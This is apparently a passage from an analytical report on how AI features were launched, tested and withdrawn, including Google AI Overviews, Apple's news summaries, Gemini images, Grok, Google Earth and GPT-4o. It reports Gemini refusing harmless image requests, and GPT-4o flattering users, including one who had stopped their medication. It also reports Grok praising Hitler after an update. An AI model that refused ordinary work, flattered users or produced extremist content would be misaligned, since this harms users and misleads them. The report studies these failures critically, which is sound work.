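Google also wrote that overviews generally don't make things up the way other language models might, but go wrong for other reasons, such as misreading a search, misreading a web page or having little good information available. This fits both the rock answer and the glue answer, which followed their sources closely. But a faithful summary of a bad page can still be dangerous, and users see the same wrong advice whatever the cause.

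By the end of May, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and user posts, and showed fewer overviews for searches where they had not helped. It also tightened the rules for health questions. Most of these changes restrict when an overview appears or which pages it can use. They make failures less likely, as Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations did, but they are not evidence that the model has become better at recognizing jokes.

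The published figures don't show how accurate the feature was. Google wrote that its tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already displayed above search results, but it gave no accuracy rate for either. The policy violation figure leaves out most ordinary errors, probably including a wrong chocolate price. The figure is also a share of unique queries, so a question that a million people ask would count only once.

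Exposure is hard to estimate for similar reasons. Hundreds of millions of people had access in the first week, but Google did not report how many saw a false answer. Shortly after launch, 9to5Google (2024) noted that overviews seemed to appear less often than they had in the trial. Roytburg cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches with an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google said the data was unrepresentative.

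The glue screenshot appeared eight days after the release began, and Google published its explanation eight days later, so detection took at most 16 days. Google fixed some faults before publishing the explanation, but the glue answer apparently lasted into June.

Both lags are much longer if the dangerous answers of August 2023 count as the same fault. In that case, Google knew nearly nine months before the general release that the system could give harmful advice by misusing its sources. The evidence suggests that Google noticed this broader fault, blocked some of the searches and accepted the remaining risk. It is less clear whether the system also repeated satire during the trial. It may never have done so, or volunteers may have seen it and not complained. Google has not published the trial's records, which could show what happened.

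### Apple's summaries before release

Apple's feature had a shorter trial, and there is much stronger evidence that people noticed the fault. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, includes a tool that condenses notifications on the iPhone's lock screen. By early August 2024, anyone with a free developer account could try the first Apple Intelligence features in a beta (an unfinished test version) of iOS 18.1, the iPhone's operating system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The summaries at first covered only Apple's Mail and Messages apps. The third beta extended them to every app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024), so from August 28 they covered news alerts too. A public beta followed in September.

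Testers found errors quickly. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested the features in September. According to TechSpot, the system summarized an alert about the brother of Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, as saying that Donald Trump had endorsed Walz. It also prioritized a scam email about Fowler's Social Security number. Apple stressed that the preview was not necessarily representative of the final product, but Siegler, in *Apple's Tricky Touting of a More Muted Intelligence*, thought the features were probably close to what Apple would release the next month.

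Siegler was right about the summaries. In October, a tester on the MacRumors forum wrote that they did "particularly badly" with grouped notifications. Four days before the release, a summary on Fowler's phone turned a news headline into "Steve Anderson urges Harris to endorse Harris". In *Tech expert reviews the highlights and lowlights of new Apple Intelligence*, Fowler reported that the summaries went badly wrong at least once or twice a day.

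Apple released the features on October 28. Users still had to request Apple Intelligence, and some had to wait a few hours for it. But once they set it up, the summaries were on by default for compatible apps, according to a MacRumors guide to turning them off. Someone who wanted help writing emails could therefore also receive rewritten news headlines, and the publishers of those headlines had no choice in the matter.

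### How several alerts become one false headline

A summary can safely leave out a word only if readers can work out the meaning from the remaining words or from what they already know. Messages in a group chat often repeat names and refer to one another, so a summary can usually drop some words safely. In *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That's not enough*, Snell (2025) contrasts these related notifications with unrelated ones, such as a set of BBC headlines, and proposes handling them separately. A headline is already a short summary by a human editor. When Apple Intelligence puts three headlines on one line, each gets only a few words, and one missing word can change the meaning.

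On November 21, a screenshot showed an Apple summary of three New York Times stories that read "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration". The first story was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. The error probably came from dropping the word "warrant", which left the summary reporting an arrest that had not happened. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.

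Combining alerts in one summary also creates more chances for an error, just as a rare fault is more likely to appear over more conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that each headline independently has a 1% chance of being summarized falsely. A summary of three headlines then has about a 3% chance of containing a false statement, and a person who receives 20 such summaries in a day has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one false statement.

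Grouping cannot explain every error, since the Harris error came from a single headline, "Fellow General Steve Anderson Tells John Kelly Why He Must Endorse Harris Now". The summary replaced Kelly, the person being urged, with Harris. Summaries of related messages can also be wrong. Android Authority's *Apple's notification summaries are the worst game of telephone ever* (2025) describes a five-minute chat about the soccer player Trinity Rodman, the daughter of the basketball player Dennis Rodman. A friend remarked that she looked like the actress Zendaya, and the summary described Dennis Rodman as Zendaya's father.

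The model's small size may have contributed to the misleading summaries. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood that they came from an Apple model with 3 billion parameters, only twice as many as the largest GPT-2 had in 2019 and small enough to run on the phone. Apple's instructions to its models included the phrase "Do not hallucinate", according to AppleInsider's *BBC cries foul over Apple Intelligence headline notification summarizations*, but this instruction gives a model no way to check whether a shortened headline still has the same meaning.

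### The BBC's complaint and the suspension

Apple Intelligence reached the United Kingdom in December 2024. The same week, an alert under the BBC's name included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. AppleInsider noted that the cause was unknown and that the original article was clear. The model may have kept Mangione and the shooting, dropped the victim, and then put Mangione in the victim's place, as it had put Harris in Kelly's.

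The BBC complained to Apple on December 13, but Apple did not respond until January. By then, MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reported two more false BBC alerts, including one that the darts player Luke Littler had already won a championship. On January 6, Apple wrote that its AI features were "in beta" and promised an update to clarify which notifications were summaries. Publishers and press groups thought this was inadequate because a clearer label would not correct false headlines.

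Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps on January 16, according to Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025). BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* explains that the suspension began with the test version of the next update, iOS 18.3. Volunteer testers therefore got the fix first, and everyone else had to wait for the finished version.

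Apple's news summaries returned in the test versions of iOS 26 in 2025, with more safeguards. Users chose whether to turn them on for news apps and saw a red warning that a summary could change a headline's meaning, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. 9to5Mac reported that each summary also had a line identifying it as Apple's work. These changes help readers judge the summaries, but they are not evidence that the summaries had become more accurate.

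### What the beta label did

During the trial, the beta label prepared testers for mistakes and may also have softened their complaints. MacSparky's *Apple Intelligence Summarization* noted that the summaries were occasionally wrong but promised to "give it some grace" because the software was in early beta. A developer that receives many such forgiving reports can easily underestimate a fault.

The label's meaning was less clear after release. Apple had said beforehand that the features would arrive "in beta", but its release-day announcement did not use the word (Apple, 2024). Snell objected that Apple could not use the label as an excuse after putting the features in finished software and advertising them heavily as a reason to buy its newest phones. The technology writer Kirk McElhearn, quoted by Tsai (2025), doubted that most people know what "beta" means.

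The label did even less to warn someone reading an alert. A small icon marked the grouped summaries, but the words appeared next to the publisher's logo, as if the publisher had written them. Apple added a clear beta label and a warning about errors only in the iOS 18.3 test version, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. The label also did not protect publishers. They had not agreed to take part in a test, and a reader who later learned that an alert was false might well blame them.

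Apple has not published how many people used the summaries or how many reported errors. The feature worked only on the iPhone 16 models, the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, and some iPads and Macs. Apple may have known less than Google about individual failures. Each phone generated its own summaries, so different users could see different versions of the same news, and AppleInsider pointed out that Apple would receive little information about the results.

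The BBC complained 46 days after the October release, and Apple announced the suspension 34 days later. The repair lag was longer for people who were not using test software. But Apple had already given Fowler statements for the September column that described the false Walz endorsement. If that counts as recognition, the detection lag was about two weeks from the beta that first included news apps, and the repair lag was more than four months. The fault was therefore present in the trial, and Apple released the feature after hearing about it. Apple may have expected to fix the errors in time, or considered them acceptable in a feature it knew would be imperfect. Tim Cook, its chief executive, had predicted in June that the results would be "short of 100%".

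## Launches without a small first stage: Gemini's images of people

Volunteers tried AI Overviews and Apple's news summaries before either reached a mass audience. The image generator that Google added to its chatbot, however, was open to users in most of the world on its first day, three months before the general release of AI Overviews. It drew the Founding Fathers of the United States as people of color and refused harmless requests. After three weeks, Google stopped it from making pictures of people. xAI, Google and Meta have since switched off other AI functions within hours or days of introducing a change.

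### The February 2024 launch

Google added image generation to its chatbot on February 1, 2024, a week before renaming the chatbot from Bard to Gemini. Google's *Bard’s latest updates* announced the feature in English "in most countries around the world, at no cost". Users typed a description, and Google's Imagen 2 model made the pictures. Google later confirmed that the feature was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, according to TechYes' *Google gemini ai photos people pause*.

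It is less certain that nobody outside Google tried the feature first. Google mentioned no outside test in the announcement or in its later explanation of the fault, but there may still have been one. The announcement does cite blind evaluations of the chatbot by outside raters, but no similar evaluations of the images. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin later said the fault was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). If outsiders did test the feature, they probably did not look for this kind of fault, or Google did not act on what they found. Leaving out much of Europe did not make the launch a small first stage, because users everywhere else got the feature at the same time.

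### Why Gemini drew the wrong people and refused harmless requests

Image generators tend to copy the imbalances in the pictures they learn from. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis that found Stable Diffusion rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. Google knew about the problem by 2022, when the researchers who developed its Imagen generator decided against a public demo, partly because of concerns about bias, according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

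Google therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people. The day after the pause, the senior vice president responsible explained the reasoning in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone in the pictures to have the same ethnicity. He also gave two causes for what went wrong.

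The first was that the tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people. On February 21, one user posted the request "Can you generate images of the Founding Fathers?" Like the request for a person walking a dog, it names no race, so a system tuned to vary race whenever the prompt leaves it open will vary it here too. But the founders' appearance is a matter of historical record, and the user expects the pictures to match it. According to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024), the same user reported that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate.

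The second cause was that the model became much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. One of Raghavan's examples of a prompt that should work is "a white veterinarian with a dog". An overcautious model may classify this prompt as offensive because it mentions race, and refuse it. Raghavan did not say whether Gemini had refused it. However, another user wrote that they had tried repeatedly to get a picture of a Caucasian man and failed, and NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that the tool often did not fulfil requests for images of white people.

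The two faults probably made each other worse. A user who got an inaccurate picture of the founders could try to correct it by adding the word "white", which could trigger a refusal. Google published no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model refused requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom", Raghavan's other example, just as often.

In AP's tests on February 23, Gemini would not make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. These refusals are weak evidence about the original fault, because Google had disabled images of people the day before and all three subjects involve crowds. In one case, though, Gemini's reply gave a different reason, which was to avoid trivializing sensitive topics.

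### What Google left unexplained

AP called Google's explanation partial, and its largest omission is how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* treats Gemini as a chatbot that rewrote users' prompts to make the results more diverse, as ChatGPT had done with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The chatbot expands a prompt such as "the Founding Fathers" to ask for people of several races, and the image model draws what the expanded prompt describes. Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean prompt rewriting, further training of the image model, or both.

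If the chatbot rewrote prompts, a reviewer could have found the fault by reading the rewritten text, without looking at any pictures, and an engineer could have changed the rewriting instructions quickly. Fixing the fault through further training takes longer and can alter other behavior. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly" and hoped to have it back within a few weeks, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). It took six months, so either the repair was harder than Hassabis expected or Google decided to check it much more thoroughly.

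Raghavan also wrote that the model became too cautious "over time", without saying when. If this happened before the launch, Google should have found it in its own tests. If it happened afterward, Google was changing a model that the public was already using. A small stage on February 1 would not have exposed a fault that arrived later, so each change would have needed its own small stage.

### From launch to pause

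The earliest complaint that Quiroz-Gutierrez reproduces is a post from February 20, nineteen days after the launch. The next day many more users shared pictures, and Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and a rival AI company, joined in. The examples included a female pope, and gay couples when users had asked for straight ones, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). AP could not verify which prompts produced the images.

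Google first tried to correct the feature while it was still running. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) reports that Google said on February 21 it was working to improve such depictions "immediately". On the morning of February 22, it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people until further notice. The detection lag was therefore at most about 20 days, and Google took roughly one more day to stop the fault. Google did not publish how many people used the feature or how many faulty pictures it made, so the exposure is unknown.

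The fault was easy to reproduce, so it is odd that it took almost three weeks to become widely known. Perhaps few people asked for historical figures, or the first users to see the pictures dismissed them and tried again. A change in the model after the launch could also explain some of the delay.

Google probably responded quickly once the complaints spread largely because of who was complaining and how loudly. Quiroz-Gutierrez links the episode to a $90 billion selloff in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, contrasted Google's quick reaction with the large body of research showing that such models erase marginalized people. Ghosh found the difference "a little difficult to square", according to AP's *Google suspends Gemini AI chatbot's ability to generate*.

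### Switching off one function

Google could stop Gemini from generating images of people without shutting down the chatbot because it ran the service itself and had built the image feature as a separate part, using Imagen 2 for pictures and a language model for text. It only had to make the app decline requests for those images. Users did not need to install anything, and Search and Google's other products were unaffected.

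Disabling one feature is faster than retraining a model and less drastic than withdrawing the whole product. It also works when the developer does not yet understand the fault, so it is useful in an emergency. A rollback would have been less useful here because the feature was new and Google had no earlier working version to restore.

However, the pause on images of people was much broader than the fault. When AP asked for a picture of a big crowd, Gemini declined. The pause affected a teacher who wanted a modern classroom scene as well as people trying to embarrass Google. It also didn't fix problems with the chatbot's text. NPR gives the example of a user who asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, to which Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. Google appears to have fixed that answer separately.

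A pause also stops users from producing new evidence, much as Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations did. In early March, Brin said that Gemini should be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. But outsiders could not check this for pictures of people during the pause, and a score on known cases is weak evidence of how the model will handle prompts nobody has thought of yet.

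### The return, subscribers first

On February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable". According to NPR, which reviewed the memo, he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, and "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". In the passage NPR quotes, he does not commit Google to a small first stage for future features.

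Google did use a limited first stage when it brought back Gemini's images of people. In late August, it announced in *New in Gemini* an early access version for subscribers to its paid Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans, starting in English. According to the statement reproduced by 9to5Google, Google had improved its evaluation sets and red-teaming, would listen to feedback from early users and expand access gradually. It still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors.

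Google expanded access slowly. Its *Release updates*, a log of changes to the chatbot, shows that Gemini Advanced subscribers could generate pictures of people from October 9, and customers with a business add-on from October 21. Free users got the feature later, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. In December 2025, Google extended image generation to users under 18 in its Workspace office software after tests designed for that age group, but did not let them upload pictures or edit the results directly (Google, 2025).

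The second launch therefore had the early stage that the first seems to have lacked. It is hard to tell how much the staging helped, because Google had also replaced Imagen 2 with a new model, Imagen 3, and made technical improvements to the product. The early users may have found little because Google had already removed the worst faults.

### Grok's sixteen hours

A routine software update can also introduce behavioral faults. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, Musk's company xAI changed code that fed into Grok, its chatbot on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update mistakenly added old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes in public replies. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot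 posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports xAI's statement that the instructions had led Grok to draw on existing posts, including extremist ones.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the public chatbot. People could still talk to Grok privately, so xAI, too, had switched off only one function. It later removed the old code and published the new system prompt. Musk gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot that follows the posts around it is also easier for users to steer.

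Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that on the evening of July 8, xAI credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly. Sixteen hours is much shorter than Gemini's three weeks, but those users were also exposed to the posts, and the quoted explanation gives no sign that xAI first tried the update on a small share of replies.

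### Two withdrawals in the summer of 2026

Google was not as careful with every later launch as it was when it brought back Gemini's images of people. On July 30, 2026, it added an image generator called Nano Banana to Google Earth, its collection of satellite and aerial pictures. Users could zoom in on a place, type what they wanted to see there and get a realistic altered view. Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* that the feature was "available globally today" to everyone using Google Earth on the web.

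Henk van Ess, a researcher who investigates public sources, asked Google's Earth AI image tool for images of a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border and a hospital with a bomb crater in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR for *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). BBC Verify made images of Russian tanks in Kyiv, and AFP made images of explosions in Paris, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. Google had said that it prevented images on harmful topics. It withdrew the tool a day after the launch, saying that some of the pictures people were sharing appeared to break its rules.

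Anyone who passed off such a picture as real would be misusing the tool, but its failure to refuse was a fault by Google's own standard. Google had relied on other restrictions instead of a small audience. Its help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, describes a visible watermark, an invisible one and a ban on downloading or sharing pictures outside Google Earth. People got around the ban by taking screenshots. In its defense, Google noted that the pictures never appeared in the main view that other people see, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). One popular account on X alleged "immediate, catastrophic damage" to trust in satellite images. The tool is unlikely to have done that much damage in a single day, especially as fakes apparently made from Google Earth pictures had already circulated during the war with Iran.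 Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat raised a more plausible worry with NPR, that governments will find it easier to dismiss real images as fake.

Meta's withdrawal three weeks earlier had a different cause, a backlash over privacy. On July 7, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, that let people make pictures from the photos on a public Instagram account by mentioning the account's name. Account owners were not notified and had to opt out, according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. Meta dropped the option on July 10 (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says the option lasted a week, but by these dates it lasted three days. Meta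 withdrew only this use of public accounts, one part of a broader set of tools (Fox Business, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*).

### Which faults a small first stage would have shown

A preview of Gemini's image feature would almost certainly have produced the historical errors. Suppose that one request in 1,000 was for people whose appearance is historically established, and that Gemini got half of them wrong. A preview of 10,000 requests would then produce about five such errors on average, with a better than 99% chance of at least one. These figures are invented, but the real error rate would have to be far lower for a preview of that size to produce none.

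Five bad pictures among 10,000 are hard to notice. The feature was open in most countries for nearly three weeks before the public complained widely, and a few thousand testers might have taken longer or said nothing. To catch the problem in a preview, Google would have had to review the historical requests itself or give testers a list of them. An employee could also have typed in twenty historical subjects before the launch, which would have taken less work than any preview. Refusals are easier to find because software can count them, and a high refusal rate for ordinary requests would have stood out even in a small group.

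Grok is the strongest example in favor of a small first stage. If xAI had sent the update to 5% of replies, it would have affected as many replies in 16 hours as the full release did in 48 minutes. The first complaints might have come later, but the update would have taken more than 13 days to affect as many replies as the full release did in 16 hours, and X users would probably have reported praise for Hitler before then. The reduction in harm could still be smaller than the reduction in affected replies, because millions of people can read one public reply. Private tests by staff might have missed the fault if they did not include real threads with extremist posts.

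For Google Earth, the choice of testers would have mattered more than their number. Google said it had seen geospatial professionals put the feature to useful work, and in its launch post it suggested reconstructing Pompeii and designing lakefront cabins. A preview full of architects and teachers might have gone very well without exposing the problem. Van Ess exposed it with just single-sentence prompts, and one skeptical investigator in a preview could have done the same.

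Releasing the tool to a small group of users first would have given much less protection against Meta's fault, because the people with reason to object were the owners of the photos. Even if only 1% of users had received the tool, those users could have made pictures from any public account that had not opted out, without the owners knowing. Meta could instead have started with the accounts of people who had agreed to let others use their photos. It would then have learned how many people were willing before it included everyone else by default.

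## The A/B test that approved a sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users before releasing it. Users in this A/B test liked the new version and were more likely to come back to it, so OpenAI gave it to everyone. Complaints about absurd flattery began almost immediately, and OpenAI withdrew the update within five days. The test had measured users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default for another hundred days.

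### How a reward for popular answers can produce flattery

In its post-mortem, OpenAI explained how it makes an update like this one. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

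A reward signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether users like it, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

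For example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The numbers in this example are invented because the post-mortem gives neither scores nor weights.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with the primary signal alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total with 60% primary, 40% thumbs | 0.64 | 0.66 |

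With the primary signal alone, the frank answer leads by 0.30, so training makes frankness more likely. With the thumbs signal added, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and training pushes the other way. The primary signal favors the frank answer by as much as before, but it now counts for less. If w is the share of the weight on the thumbs signal, the flattering answer wins whenever

0.5w > 0.3(1 − w)

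which means whenever w is above 37.5%. A lead of 0.02 is small, but training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, and the effect can accumulate.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and how fresh its data was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. In the example, a 30% weight on the thumbs signal leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.06. If two other changes each add 0.04 to the flattering answer's total, either one alone still leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. A developer who tested each change separately would approve them all.

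The training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the most likely main cause. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI's teams reached this conclusion when they examined the update, finding that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious about blaming memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, because it had no evidence of a broad effect.

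Earlier research also supports the explanation. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Sharma and colleagues of five older models, including GPT-4. In that study, answers that matched the user's stated view often got higher preference ratings, and training for those ratings could make a model less truthful. Retraining the April model without the thumbs signal would be a more direct test, but the post-mortem does not describe one.

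### The checks before the launch

OpenAI began with offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of questions, to test math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

That gap is hard to excuse because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

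Employees who specialize in the model's behavior also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, the Model Behavior team found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language, and created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

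Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery in Slack but did not record a formal objection. The difference still matters because a manager can reasonably discount a vague feeling about tone but has less excuse for ignoring a description of the fault.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress. The update presumably passed the safety evaluations, since OpenAI says it runs them before an A/B test, but the post-mortem gives no scores. Most of these tests would not have caught sycophancy, because users who want praise for a bad plan aren't malicious.

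Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes. More time would have helped only if testers had used it to check for flattery.

The A/B test compared a handful of candidate versions that had scored well on intelligence and safety. A version that employees later called HH performed best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The test also covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of feedback it had used in training. High ratings were therefore weak evidence that the model had improved.

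OpenAI lists the expert checks before the A/B test, while the Times places the Model Behavior team's check after it. If the Times is right, the experts had to argue against a favorable result that managers had already seen. If OpenAI is, the company exposed users to a version its own specialists already doubted. Either way, whoever made the final decision knew about both the doubts and the favorable results.

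OpenAI could have spent a few days testing the experts' complaint before deciding whether to launch, for example by asking people to grade both versions' answers to a few hundred bad business plans written by others. There was some case for launching despite the complaint, because experts on tone could object to almost any change, and a company that lets taste overrule data will sometimes block real improvements. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the experts had noticed a problem that its other tests had missed.

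### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

A larger test reduces random error, but it doesn't change what the test measures. Let V be the change in approval that comes from answers being more or less useful, and F the extra approval that comes from flattery. The test measures

V + F + random error

More ratings reduce only the random error. Suppose the new version's answers are less useful, which lowers approval by 1 percentage point, but its flattery raises approval by 2 points. The test will then tend to show a 1-point improvement.

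If about 70% of ratings are favorable and each version receives 5,000 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. A 1-point improvement could easily be due to chance, so a cautious manager might hesitate to approve the new model. With 100,000 ratings for each version, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, which puts the same improvement nearly five standard errors from zero. The manager would then approve the worse model with much more confidence.

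There is good evidence that F is often positive. A 2026 study in Science by Cheng and colleagues, summarized by Wu and colleagues, examined 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

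A longer test with the same measures would have had a similar problem, because return visits would count as a success even if flattery caused them. OpenAI had already worked with MIT on a monthlong study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This does not establish that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use it more. But the finding was a good reason not to treat frequent return visits as evidence that a version was good for its users.

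A longer test could have helped if people grew tired of the praise. OpenAI said in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But complaints came within a day or two of the release, so boredom is unlikely to be the main reason the public reaction differed from the test results.

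A better explanation may be that the public could compare answers. Someone told that their plan is brilliant may believe it, but the praise is much less convincing when hundreds of strangers post screenshots of the same thing. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Many others could have liked the new version, as users in the A/B test did.

OpenAI needed a different measure to catch the fault, such as grading a random sample of answers for unwarranted praise. It could have graded answers from the A/B test, or it could have run the new model on past conversations and graded those answers before any user saw the model.

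### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI expected the April 24–25 update to be fairly subtle and did not plan to announce it, though Sam Altman posted that it had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users soon posted examples of the model's sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) highlights one from Reddit, in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius. The user said it had also recommended investing $30,000. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". In another reported case, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

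OpenAI said it recognized the problem on Sunday, April 27, but Altman had noticed at least part of it earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on Saturday that he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and had promised a fix. OpenAI may have taken until Sunday partly because it was still deciding how serious the flattery was.

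OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday, spreading it over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the older version overnight, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would have it later that day.

A new system prompt is much quicker than a rollback, but it doesn't change the trained model. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft during the Sydney episode, argued that a prompt cannot simply switch off sycophancy that a model learned in training.

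The old prompt may have contributed to the fault. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, posted that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison thought OpenAI had probably removed a line telling the model to "Try to match the user’s vibe", but noted that the company had not confirmed this. If the prompt had been the main cause, changing it on Sunday should have been enough, but OpenAI went ahead with the rollback and later attributed the fault mostly to training.

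### Which promised changes OpenAI made

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, give expert checks more weight, make its announcements clearer and, in some cases, add an "alpha" stage for users who opted in.

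The clearest progress was in measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and its replacement, gpt-5-main. OpenAI had the models answer a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could draw out a bad response. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 while gpt-5-main scored 0.052. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training, so that training directly penalized flattery.

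OpenAI also added the missing measure of sycophancy to its A/B tests. In early tests of gpt-5-main, it checked a random sample of answers and found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This is much better evidence than a thumbs-up rate because it measures sycophancy directly. But the card does not report how common sycophancy was with GPT-4o, so readers can't work out how many sycophantic answers remained.

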